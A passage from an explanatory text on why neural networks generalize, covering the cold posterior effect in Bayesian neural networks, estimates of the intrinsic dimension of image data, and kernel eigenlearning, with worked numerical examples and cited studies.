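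Other optimizers can break the symmetry. Adam, a popular variant of SGD, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so rotating the inputs changes what it learns. But shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way still has no effect on what it learns. Li and colleagues therefore constructed a second task, with two white pixels on a black strip of d pixels. The learner has to tell whether the two are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Any learner that is unaffected by shuffling needs at least d/10 examples to reach an error of 25%. For a strip of 1,000 pixels, that is at least 100 examples, while a convolutional network that fits its training set needs only nine for a 99% chance of making no errors.

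The convolutional network's advantage depends on the order of the pixels. If we shuffled the pixels in every strip in the same way, the fully connected network would learn just as well, but the convolutional network would lose the neighbouring pixels that its filters rely on.

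## What does the cold posterior effect say about Bayesian priors?

Gradient descent returns a single setting of the weights. A *Bayesian neural network* averages over many settings instead. It has an explicit prior, usually an independent normal distribution centred on zero for each weight. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, and the network then predicts

P(label y for input x) = average of P(y | x, w) over weights w drawn from the posterior

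If the prior and the likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, predicting with the Bayesian posterior gives the lowest possible expected log loss. In 2020, however, researchers improved the predictions of Bayesian neural networks by deliberately sharpening the posterior. They suspected the prior. Others have since blamed the labels, the handling of the training images and the approximations used to compute the posterior.

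### Cooling a posterior

The distortion is easiest to define with the *energy* of a weight setting:

U(w) = −ln(probability of the training labels given w) − ln(prior density of w)

posterior at temperature T ∝ exp(−U(w) / T)

At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule. A *cold posterior* raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, with T below 1. At T = 1/10, every training example counts ten times. Some researchers temper only the likelihood, which can have the opposite effect.

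Suppose there are only two possible networks. Network A has a prior probability of 0.8 and gives the training labels a probability of 0.2. Network B has a prior probability of 0.2 and gives the labels a probability of 0.6.

| Temperature | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 57% | 43% |
| T = 1/2, whole posterior | 64% | 36% |
| T = 1/10, whole posterior | 95% | 5% |
| T = 1/2, likelihood only | 31% | 69% |
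| T = 1/10, likelihood only | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Cooling the whole posterior strengthens whichever network was already ahead. Cooling the likelihood alone favours the network that fits the labels best.

With a normal prior, cooling the whole posterior is the same as cooling only the likelihood and using a narrower prior. This is because raising a normal density to the power 1/T gives another normal density with T times the variance.

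*The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) points out that, in regression with normally distributed noise, cooling the likelihood gives the exact posterior of the same model with T times the noise variance, so lowering the temperature is equivalent to assuming less noise. The usual likelihood for classification has no such noise setting. At T = 1/2, predicted probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, which add up to 0.58 rather than 1, so they aren't a probability distribution over the classes.

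The random networks in the previous section had to fit every training example, so their likelihood was either 0 or 1. Cooling it would make no difference, because raising 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged. Bayesian neural networks usually have a likelihood that allows some training errors, so the temperature affects how well they fit the training data.

### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a text network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They sampled weights by adding noise to stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The amount of noise depends on the temperature T, and at T = 0 the method becomes ordinary SGD with momentum.

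At T = 1, the average over sampled ResNets had a test accuracy of 88.2%, while a single network trained by SGD reached 92.2%. Below T = 1/10, the average did better than the single network, even at T = 1/10,000. The best temperatures for the film reviews were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this improvement at temperatures below 1 the *cold posterior effect*. They also found that earlier researchers had often used temperatures below 1, in one case because of a programming mistake.

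The puzzle is that the average at T = 1 does worse than averages at lower temperatures. The comparison with a single network matters less, because averaging several networks usually helps whether or not the average is Bayesian.

Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether their sampler caused the cold posterior effect. They generated artificial data from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best on average, and compared their sampler with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), which samples from the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Both methods did best at T = 1. For the real data, they estimated how well T = 1 would do with infinitely many samples, and the estimate was still worse than the result from a cold posterior.

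*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) later ran HMC on a full ResNet, using 512 specialized chips and more computation than 60 million passes of SGD through the data. At T = 1, the type of sampler Wenzel and colleagues used was about 2.2 percentage points less accurate than HMC on CIFAR-10, although two simpler noisy-gradient samplers came within about 0.3 points. Sampling error may therefore contribute to the cold posterior effect, but it is probably too small to explain the whole gain from cooling, which is roughly five or six points on CIFAR-10.

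The case against the prior had several parts:

- Networks drawn from the prior assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes.
- Changing the variance of the normal prior did not remove the effect.
- In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as the number of layers or units grew.
- With fewer film reviews to learn from, so that the prior mattered more, the average at T = 1 deteriorated faster than SGD.

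The first observation is weaker evidence than it seems. A network that gives every image the same class computes a constant function, and earlier experiments with random networks treated a preference for such functions as simplicity bias. Training labels from ten classes quickly make a constant function unlikely. The last observation did not hold for images, where SGD's performance fell more with small training sets. Wenzel and colleagues called these results inconclusive, though they thought the prior was partly responsible.

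### Labels that several people agreed on

*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) describes an alternative explanation that Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2021. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 contain only images with clear labels, often because several people had to agree on them. Aitchison argued that a Bayesian neural network should use a cold posterior to account for this selection.

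For example, suppose two people label each image independently, and the dataset keeps only the images on which they agree. If each person calls an image a frog with probability 0.7 and a truck with probability 0.3, they agree on "frog" with probability 0.49 and on "truck" with probability 0.09. These are exactly the cooled probabilities at T = 1/2. With the remaining probability of 0.42, they disagree and the image is thrown out.

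Aitchison's account explains what the missing probability represents. Wenzel and colleagues had considered assigning it to an extra outcome, but rejected the idea because they thought that outcome was impossible. In Aitchison's account, the outcome does occur, but the images it occurs for are removed from the dataset.

CIFAR-10 has the same curated labels in experiments where the cold posterior effect is tiny or absent, which is a problem for the curation explanation. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that curation explains only part of the effect. But curation alone can be enough in some settings. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci, Roth and colleagues produced the effect with each of these three factors on its own.

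### Flipped and shifted images

*Data augmentation* trains a network on altered copies of each image. Wenzel and colleagues flipped images horizontally and shifted them by up to four pixels. When Izmailov and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code but without augmentation, the cold posterior effect disappeared. They concluded that it was "largely an artifact of data augmentation".

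Augmentation complicates the likelihood. Suppose a network gives the label "frog" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.4 for its mirror image. There are at least three ways to score it:

| Treatment of the two versions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One label for an image in an unknown version | (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 | 0.65 |
| Usual practice, averaging the logarithms | √(0.9 × 0.4) | 0.60 |
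| Two separate observations | 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.36 |

Usual practice counts each version as half an observation. According to Marek and colleagues, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) showed that this undercounts the data and makes the network underfit. In this example, T = 1/2 would restore the score of 0.36. Wenzel and colleagues, however, concluded from their own analysis that augmentation should not change the number of examples. After all, nobody labeled the mirrored frog a second time. Augmentation expresses a belief that mirroring doesn't change the class, so how strongly to count the copies is partly a question about prior knowledge.

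The table combines CIFAR-10 accuracies from the three groups. Their networks and training sets differed slightly.

| Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Average at T = 1 | 88.2% (Wenzel) | 87.1% (Wenzel) |
| Cold average | about 94% (Marek) | 87.8% (Wenzel) |
| Single network, SGD | 92.2% (Wenzel) | 83.4% (Izmailov) |

Augmentation greatly improves the cold average and the single network but hardly changes the average at T = 1. Removing augmentation therefore closes the gap between the two averages mostly by making the cold one worse. Izmailov and colleagues' HMC average reached 89.6% without augmentation at T = 1. It beat SGD and an average of 50 SGD networks (88.5%) under the same conditions, but not the single network that Wenzel and colleagues had trained with augmentation.

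"Artifact" fairly describes the original comparison, but it doesn't explain why the standard posterior makes such poor use of augmentation, which is a helpful technique. Undercounting can't be the whole answer, since Marek and colleagues report that Nabarro and colleagues (2022) developed a more principled form of augmentation and still found the effect.

Augmentation also can't explain the result for film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues used none there. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the same type of text network at six temperatures between 0.03 and 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy. The two groups used different samplers and priors. Wenzel and colleagues' prior had a variance of 1, while Izmailov and colleagues used about 1/50 in this experiment. Cooling Wenzel and colleagues' posterior to T = 0.02 would narrow their prior to about the same variance, so some of their gain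 from cooling may have come from a better prior width. However, Izmailov and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances worked well.

### Better priors

If the normal prior is the problem, a different prior should do well at T = 1. Fortuin and colleagues (2021) examined the weights of networks trained by SGD and then tried priors that resembled them, either *heavy-tailed* priors, which make very large weights more likely, or priors with correlations between weights. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that heavy-tailed priors reduce the cold posterior effect. In Izmailov and colleagues' test on film reviews, however, accuracy was 86.6% with a normal prior, 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior and 86.3% with a mixture of two normal distributions. They concluded that the prior over functions depends more on the architecture than on the distribution of the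 weights.

Marek and colleagues found that widening a normal prior makes networks drawn from it more confident in their predictions, but had almost no effect on confidence after training. At T = 1, posterior samples had low confidence whatever the width. With a cold posterior, confidence after training could reach 99% even when networks drawn from the prior had the lowest possible confidence, about 10%.

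Kapoor and colleagues therefore put the prior on the predictions. They argued that CIFAR-10 has few labeling errors, while Bayesian networks trained with augmentation behave as if there were many. A *Dirichlet prior* can correct this. For each training image it adds

(α − 1) × Σ ln(predicted probability of class k)

to the logarithm of the prior, where the sum runs over all classes. With α below 1, the prior favours predictions that give some classes a probability near zero. Unfortunately, the term grows without limit as a predicted probability approaches zero, so the prior isn't a valid distribution over weights. Kapoor and colleagues used an approximation, which matched the accuracy of a cold posterior. But Marek and colleagues showed that it changes the likelihood as well as the prior, and that neither change is sufficient by itself.

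Marek and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping the logarithms from falling below a chosen value, such as −10. At T = 1, their *DirClip* prior raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly matching a cold posterior. This is the best evidence that changing the prior alone can replace cooling.

It has practical problems. With α below 0.8, sampling from random starting weights ended at 10% accuracy, because the sampler became confident in wrong classes. The researchers had to start instead from networks that already fit the training set perfectly. They also needed about 200 sampled networks to match the log loss that a cold posterior reached with about 20.

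A second prior shows more directly what cooling does. For each training image, it multiplies the prior by

(highest predicted probability)^(1/T − 1)

At T = 1/2, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 gets a factor of 0.9 from this prior and 0.9 from the ordinary likelihood. The product is 0.81, the same as the cold likelihood. If the network gives 0.9 to a wrong class and 0.1 to the correct one, the product is 0.09, but the cold likelihood is 0.01. Marek and colleagues couldn't sample from the posterior with this prior, because the sampler gets stuck at confident mistakes. They see a cold posterior as a practical approximation to it.

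Both priors use the training images but not their labels. They encode the belief that these images have clear labels, without favouring frog over truck for any of them. So their success is evidence that the standard model assumes too much label noise, but much weaker evidence that a normal prior on the weights favours the wrong kinds of function.

### Where the dispute stands

Many researchers now accept that the cold posterior effect has several causes, all of which make the posterior fit the training data too loosely. The 2024 thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* argues that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to the effect only if the Bayesian posterior underfits. A wrong model can also call for the opposite correction, a temperature above 1. Wenzel and colleagues note that statisticians had studied such temperatures as a way to correct for wrong models.

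The thesis also shows that a cold posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior of another model, with both a different likelihood and a different prior. This settles an earlier disagreement. Wilson and Izmailov had claimed in 2020 that changing the likelihood was enough, and Wenzel and colleagues pointed out that they had left out a correction. The cooled probabilities have to be divided by their sum Z to give a valid likelihood:

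cooled likelihood = valid likelihood × Z

Since Z doesn't depend on which label is correct, it can become part of the prior. At T = 1/2, predicted probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give Z = 0.98, while 0.5 and 0.5 give Z = 0.5. The new prior therefore favours confident networks, as do the priors Marek and colleagues designed.

More recently, *Priors Matter* (2025) also found a benefit from cooling in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Across five temperatures and 50 runs of simple video games, colder posteriors were associated with better performance. These games had no curated labels, so Aitchison's explanation doesn't apply.

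*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that an approximation can cause the cold posterior effect even if the prior and likelihood are correct. *Mean-field variational inference* treats the weights as independent, although the data usually make them dependent. If the posterior is a multivariate normal distribution, this can make the predictions too uncertain, and a suitable temperature below 1 then recovers the exact Bayesian predictions. Someone who saw only that lowering the temperature improved the predictions might wrongly conclude that the prior was at fault.

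### What the effect can show about a prior

T = 1 is guaranteed to be best on average only if the prior, the likelihood and the calculation of the posterior are all correct. If a lower temperature reliably does better, at least one of them must be wrong, but we can't tell from the temperature which one. Even if the calculation is exact, we can move the factor Z between the prior and the likelihood without changing any prediction.

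Long HMC runs can test whether the cold posterior effect comes from computing the posterior inaccurately, and asking several people to label the same images would show how noisy the labels are. If the computation were accurate and the model's assumptions about label noise were right, the prior would be the most likely cause. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the model's treatment of noise and augmentation is a more likely cause.

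A prior may be poor even if its posterior needs no cooling. Izmailov and colleagues tested their HMC average on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Its accuracy fell to 70.9%, compared with 77.0% for the average of 50 SGD networks. Lower temperatures made the HMC average more robust. The prior had seemed adequate only because the original test images resembled the training images.

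Even with a plain normal prior on its weights and no cooling, the ResNet classified about 88% of images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Cooling adds much less than this gain over guessing. Whatever is wrong with the standard Bayesian model, the architecture and that simple prior already supply most of the inductive bias the network needs for these images.

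## How low-dimensional are natural data, and does it matter?

An inductive bias helps only if the data have a matching property. For photographs, a popular candidate is low dimension. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, but a random list of that length looks like static, so photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, that part lies close to a smooth surface, or *manifold*, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels.

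The *intrinsic dimension* of the data is the number of coordinates that we need locally to describe where they lie. For example, suppose a camera takes many pictures of one face, and only the pose and the lighting change. Each picture has 64 × 64 = 4,096 brightness values, but three numbers are enough to specify the pose and the lighting. The pictures therefore form a curved three-dimensional surface in a space of 4,096 dimensions. (Some researchers also use the term for the number of adjustable directions a network needs in training, which is a different quantity.)

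### Measuring dimension from two neighbours

For real datasets nobody knows the surface, so researchers estimate its dimension from the distances between data points. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, use only two distances for each point: r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. The argument is short:

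1. Suppose the data have dimension d and are spread evenly around a point, at least as far as its second neighbour. The amount of data within a distance r then grows in proportion to r^d.
2. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within the distance r₂.
3. The ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a number μ if the nearest neighbour is closer than r₂/μ. That smaller region makes up a share μ^(−d) of the larger one, so

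probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds μ = μ^(−d)

On a curve, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. On a two-dimensional surface a quarter do, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand. The density of the data cancels out because it affects both distances equally. Taking logarithms gives

−ln(share of points with a ratio above μ) = d × ln μ

so d is the slope of a straight line through the origin. Here are five points from an imaginary dataset:

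| Point | r₁ | r₂ | Ratio | ln(ratio) | Share with a larger ratio | −ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.22 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 60% | 0.51 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.47 | 40% | 0.92 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.66 | 2.2 | 0.79 | 20% | 1.61 |
| E | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 1.61 | 0% | undefined |

The best-fitting line through the first four points has a slope of 2.0, so the data seem to be two-dimensional. Facco and colleagues always drop the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few extreme values can tilt the line. In a test on 20-dimensional data with many outliers, dropping these points raised the estimate from 6 to 22. For 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they estimated a dimension of 2.01.

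### Noise, curvature and sample size

Noise raises the estimate. Suppose the data lie on a plane, apart from slight noise in 20 other directions. While neighbours are far apart compared with the noise, the estimate is close to 2. With more data, neighbours get closer until noise makes up much of the distance between them, and the estimate rises. Facco and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation on subsets of different sizes and look for a range where the estimate stays constant. For 1,032 handwritten 2s from MNIST, it stayed at about 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images, and using all the images would have given a higher value. For the pictures of a face, it settled at 3.5.

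A curved surface requires more data than a flat one, because it looks flat only at short distances. If a Swiss roll is tightly wound and has few points on it, a point's nearest neighbours may even be on the next layer.

High dimension makes both problems harder to fix. Halving the distance between neighbours takes 2^d times as many points, which is four times as many in two dimensions but about a trillion times in 40. With too few points, estimates for high-dimensional data are often too low. The estimate also depends on the scale. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) therefore extends the method to ratios of distances to farther neighbours, which makes it more robust to noise and shows how the estimated dimension changes with distance.

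### Estimates for images

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used an older, related method that averages the logarithms of such ratios over the k nearest neighbours.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimate, k = 3 | Estimate, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
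| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

Other methods give different estimates. For CIFAR-10, the two-neighbour method gave 11, a method based on paths between neighbours gave 7, and one that corrects for curvature and uneven density gave 96. The two-neighbour method also gave MNIST a higher dimension than CIFAR-10, which is hard to believe.

To compare methods of estimating intrinsic dimension, Pope and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. Fixing all but 16 of those numbers at zero limits the pictures' intrinsic dimension to at most 16. With 10,000 pictures of basenjis (a breed of dog) and k = 20, their preferred method gave estimates of 19 for 16 free numbers, 28 for 32, 32 for 64 and 31 for 128. It slightly overestimated the dimension with 16 free numbers and gave almost the same estimate for 64 as for 128.

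These free numbers set only an upper limit on the true dimension, so it could have stopped rising too. A second test rules out this explanation. Pope and colleagues added noise with 256 independent directions to CIFAR-10, which raises the dimension to at least 256, but the estimates were only 20 to 28. The noise was weak compared with the differences between images, so a method based on neighbours mostly missed it. The estimate of 43 for ImageNet is therefore decent evidence that ImageNet is more varied than MNIST, but poor evidence that 43 numbers can describe a photograph.

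### Estimates from diffusion models

*Diffusion models* are networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, showed how to use one to estimate intrinsic dimension. They make many slightly noisy copies of an image and record the direction in which the model would move each one. If the noise is small enough, these directions all point back to the surface at right angles to it, so the number of independent directions equals the number of pixels minus the intrinsic dimension.

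In a 100-dimensional space, this method estimated 11 dimensions for a 10-dimensional sphere and 51 for a 50-dimensional one. It correctly estimated 1 for a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, while a method that fits flat surfaces estimated 98.

Newer estimates of the intrinsic dimension of real images are much higher than older ones. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites values of 66 for the digit 1 in MNIST and 152 for the digit 9, and describes estimates based on nearest neighbours as severe underestimates.

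Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, made the calculation fast enough for Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose pictures have about a million values. They measure how the density of noisy data at an image changes with the amount of noise. Noise of size σ spreads the data out in every direction perpendicular to the surface, so with D values per image

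density at the image ∝ σ^(d − D)

For a curve in ordinary space, d − D is −2, and halving the noise makes the density four times as high. For a surface, d − D is −1, and the density only doubles. The resulting dimension estimates agree well with how far an image can be compressed, but they change with the architecture of the diffusion model. *Losing dimensions* (2024) found that a diffusion model trained on too few examples shows a lower dimension than the true one. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) describes the statistical theory of such estimates as still developing.

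Every method puts the dimension of images well below the number of pixels, but for MNIST the estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

### One surface or many?

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, doubt that image data does, since images of the digit 8 can vary in more ways than images of a 1. They propose that images lie on a *union of manifolds*, separate surfaces of different dimensions that correspond roughly to the classes. Their estimates of dimension varied widely between the classes of every dataset they tried except SVHN.

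Brown and colleagues tested whether the surfaces are separate with generators that transform a continuous cloud of random numbers. Such a generator can't produce two disconnected groups of images without also producing some in between. On CIFAR-10, training one generator per class, with the same total computation, gave more realistic images than a single generator, while splitting the data at random gave less realistic ones. This is indirect evidence, since a generator may also do better on one class because its task is easier. On CIFAR-100 the separate generators did worse, which they attribute to the small number of images per class.

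Photographs may also depart from the hypothesis because distant parts of an image can vary independently, in which case their dimensions add up. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites the finding that patches of 3 by 3 pixels lie close to a two-dimensional surface. A hundred such patches would have 200 dimensions in total if they varied independently. The paper therefore suggests a different regularity, in which pixels depend mainly on their neighbours.

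For text, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the embeddings of four language models, including GPT-2. They counted how many tokens (words or fragments of words) lie within a distance r of a given token. On a smooth d-dimensional surface this number grows as r^d, so its logarithm plotted against ln r should be a straight line with slope d. A significant change of slope at short distances counts against the manifold hypothesis.

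Between 33 and 68 tokens per model failed the test, out of vocabularies of 32,016 to 50,257. That is about one token in a thousand, but a manifold has to be smooth everywhere. At the significance threshold of 0.001, about 50 of GPT-2's tokens would fail by chance, so the result depends on the correction for multiple tests that Robinson and colleagues report making. The test also can't distinguish a sharp corner from a tight bend. Since the models learn their embeddings in training, a failure may reflect the training as much as the language.

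### Why dimension affects the number of examples

A learner can predict a smooth target well if each new input has a training example nearby. With N examples on a d-dimensional surface, the typical distance to the nearest one shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, use the resulting limit for networks that fit their training data perfectly:

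loss ≤ constant × K × N^(−1/d)

Here K is the steepness of the target, meaning the most its label can change per unit of distance. The number of pixels doesn't appear. To halve this limit, a learner needs 2^d times as many examples:

| Intrinsic dimension | Factor by which the data must grow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 26 (an estimate for CIFAR-10) | 67 million |
| 152 (an estimate for the digit 9) | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |

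Pope and colleagues tested the effect of dimension with the image generator BigGAN. They generated pictures of basenjis and beagles by varying 16, 32, 64 or 128 of its input numbers, then trained an 18-layer ResNet to tell the two breeds apart. The network needed more training pictures to reach a given test error when more input numbers varied. When they kept all 128 varying and resized the pictures, from 16 to 256 pixels on each side, the number of training pictures needed hardly changed.

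This is good evidence that the number of pixels matters little. The effect of dimension is harder to isolate, because extra free numbers also make the dogs look more varied. Real datasets mostly followed the same order, with MNIST easiest and ImageNet hardest, but some curves crossed when there were few examples.

Within a dataset, the link between dimension and accuracy is weak. Brown and colleagues found that CIFAR-100 classes of higher dimension were harder to classify, but the correlations between dimension and accuracy were only −0.24 to −0.27 for three networks. Dimension therefore accounts for about 7% of the variance in accuracy between classes.

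The formula alone also can't explain why networks succeed. If CIFAR-10 has 26 dimensions, going from one training image to 50,000 reduces the distance between a test image and its nearest training image by only about a third. Yet the small Inception network labeled 86% of test images correctly after training on 50,000. This suggests the network relied on more than having a similar image in its training set.

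### Labels matter too

Konz and Mazurowski compared four natural image datasets with seven medical ones, including brain scans and chest X-rays. They trained six networks on two-class training sets of 500 to 1,750 images. Loss generally rose with a dataset's intrinsic dimension in both groups, but networks did much worse on medical datasets than on natural ones for which it was similar.

Konz and Mazurowski attribute this at least partly to K, which they call *label sharpness*. A small tumour changes the label of a scan but hardly changes its pixels. They estimated K from the most similar pair of images with different labels among 1,000, and such pairs were about 2.5 times closer together in the medical datasets. A single mislabeled image can change an estimate based on one pair. They also say that other differences between the datasets could be responsible.

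The random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a cleaner demonstration. Randomizing the labels left the images and their intrinsic dimension unchanged, but the networks' test accuracy fell to chance.

Even one-dimensional data can't be learned well from a limited sample if the labels are arbitrary. Suppose a camera photographs a car on a turntable. The pictures all lie on a closed curve. If the label says whether the car's left or right side faces the camera, it changes only twice per turn, and a learner that copies the label of the nearest of 100 random photographs is wrong about 1% of the time. Suppose instead that the curve is divided into a million equal arcs and a coin toss decides the label of each, as in the earlier example of randomly labeled stripes. With 10,000 photographs, every learner has an average error of at least 49.5%.

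Low dimension isn't necessary for learning either. The PAC guarantee for conjunctions of 100 yes/no attributes holds even if all the attributes vary independently.

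## Does the explanation lie in the network or in the data?

A target can be easy for one learner and hard for another, so an account of generalization needs facts about both. For most networks, nobody can calculate how much each side contributes. *Kernel regression* is an exception. It measures the similarity of two inputs x and x′ by a fixed function K(x, x′), called the *kernel*, and predicts

prediction for x = a₁ K(x, x₁) + … + a_n K(x, x_n)

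where x₁ to x_n are the training inputs and the weights a₁ to a_n make the predictions fit the training labels exactly. Very wide neural networks trained by gradient descent behave almost like kernel regression, with a kernel that depends on their architecture. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, worked out which targets such a learner can learn from n examples.

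### One kernel, two targets

The eight figures are enough for an exact example. Let the similarity of two figures be 2 to the power of the number of attributes they share, so it is 8 for identical figures and 1 for figures with nothing in common. Code yes as 1 and no as −1, and take the first four examples from the earlier table. The small red square and the big red circle are a yes, while the small blue square and the big blue circle are a no. The weights that fit these labels are 0.2 for the two red figures and −0.2 for the two blue ones. For the unseen big red square, the prediction is

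0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8

The other unseen red figure also gets 0.8, and the two unseen blue figures get −0.8.

These examples fit two rules, "red" and "odd" (yes if an odd number of "big", "red" and "circle" are true), but the rules disagree about all four unseen figures. With the same training data and the same kernel, kernel regression gives the right sign for every figure if the target is "red" but the wrong sign for every unseen figure if the target is "odd".

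Simon and colleagues measure success by *learnability*:

learnability of f = average over all inputs of f(x) × prediction for x

Here the prediction comes from training on f's own labels, and f is scaled so that its average square is 1. "Red" has a learnability of (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.8) / 8 = 0.9, and "odd" has (4 × 1 − 4 × 0.8) / 8 = 0.1.

Every kernel has a set of *eigenfunctions*. If φ is one of them, averaging K(x, x′) × φ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives φ(x) multiplied by a number λ, the *eigenvalue* of φ. Each eigenfunction has a learnability between 0 and 1. The table lists all eight eigenfunctions of this kernel. The last column uses a second kernel, which counts shared attributes in the alternative vocabulary from the discussion of Goodman, where "odd" is a basic attribute and "red" is a combination of three.

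| Rule | Eigenvalue, first kernel | Learnability, first kernel | Learnability, second kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| always yes | 3.375 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| red | 1.125 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| big | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| circle | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| big circle or small square | 0.375 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| big and red, or neither | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| red and circle, or neither | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| odd | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
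| Total | | 4 | 4 |

Both totals equal n, the number of training examples. Simon and colleagues proved that the learnabilities add up to exactly n for any kernel and any complete set of functions that are uncorrelated in the way these eight are. This is because kernel regression projects the target onto an n-dimensional space of functions, and the total learnability is the dimension of that space. With a *ridge* penalty, which lets the predictions miss the training labels slightly, the total is lower.

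In the example, the four seen figures contribute 0.5 to each rule's learnability, or 4 across the eight rules. That is the full total, so the contributions from the unseen figures add up to zero, as Schaffer's law would suggest. Simon and colleagues consider the learnability law more informative than Wolpert's theorem because it needs only eight rules, while the theorem averages over all 256 labelings.

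### Which functions get the learnability?

Averaged over training sets, the learnability of an eigenfunction without a ridge penalty is approximately

learnability of eigenfunction i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ)

where κ is the number that makes the learnabilities add up to n. More data lower κ, so functions with smaller eigenvalues become learnable. For four of the eight figures, κ is about 0.65, and the formula gives 0.63 for "red" and 0.16 for "odd". The exact averages over all 70 ways to choose four figures are 0.65 and 0.14.

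Most targets are mixtures of eigenfunctions. If a share s_i of the target's average square comes from eigenfunction i, then

learnability of the target = Σ s_i × learnability of eigenfunction i

This is the same kind of sum as Wolpert's inner product between learner and target, but here both parts can be measured. The kernel and the distribution of inputs determine the eigenvalues, and the labels determine the shares. Predicting test error requires both the learnabilities and the shares.

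Some short rules do badly. The expected squared error is at least (1 − learnability)², and for parity, the rule "odd" extended to d attributes, Simon and colleagues use this to show that an error of ε requires at least

n = 2^(d−1) × (1 − √ε)

examples when d is odd. With 21 attributes and ε = 0.25, that is 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs. The result covers every kernel that is unaffected by rotating the inputs, including those of fully connected networks.

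Simon and colleagues also trained real networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. The learnabilities closely matched the formula's predictions on artificial tasks and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The formula rests on an assumption that experiments support but nobody has proved in general. A more serious limitation is that a kernel stays fixed, while ordinary networks can learn their own measure of similarity. Wilson gives the example of predicting which way a face is turned. Two faces at the same angle can differ greatly in their pixels, but a trained network may represent them as similar. In such a network the data shape both the target and the similarities, which makes it even harder to attribute generalization to the network or the data alone.

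### Explanations that start from the data

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?*, argue that networks don't need to represent most functions, because the ones physicists care about are usually low-order polynomials, often with symmetries and with interactions only between neighbours. There are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions of n yes/no variables, so specifying an arbitrary one takes 2^n bits. For n above 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe, so no real network can represent most of these functions. But a polynomial in 260 variables that multiplies at most two of them together has only 33,931 coefficients. If each variable interacts only with its neighbours, the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the number of variables.

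Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, accept that facts about the world matter but doubt that this argument explains image recognition. The argument gives no reason to think that the function from pixels to "dog" is a low-order polynomial. They look instead at the statistics of images.

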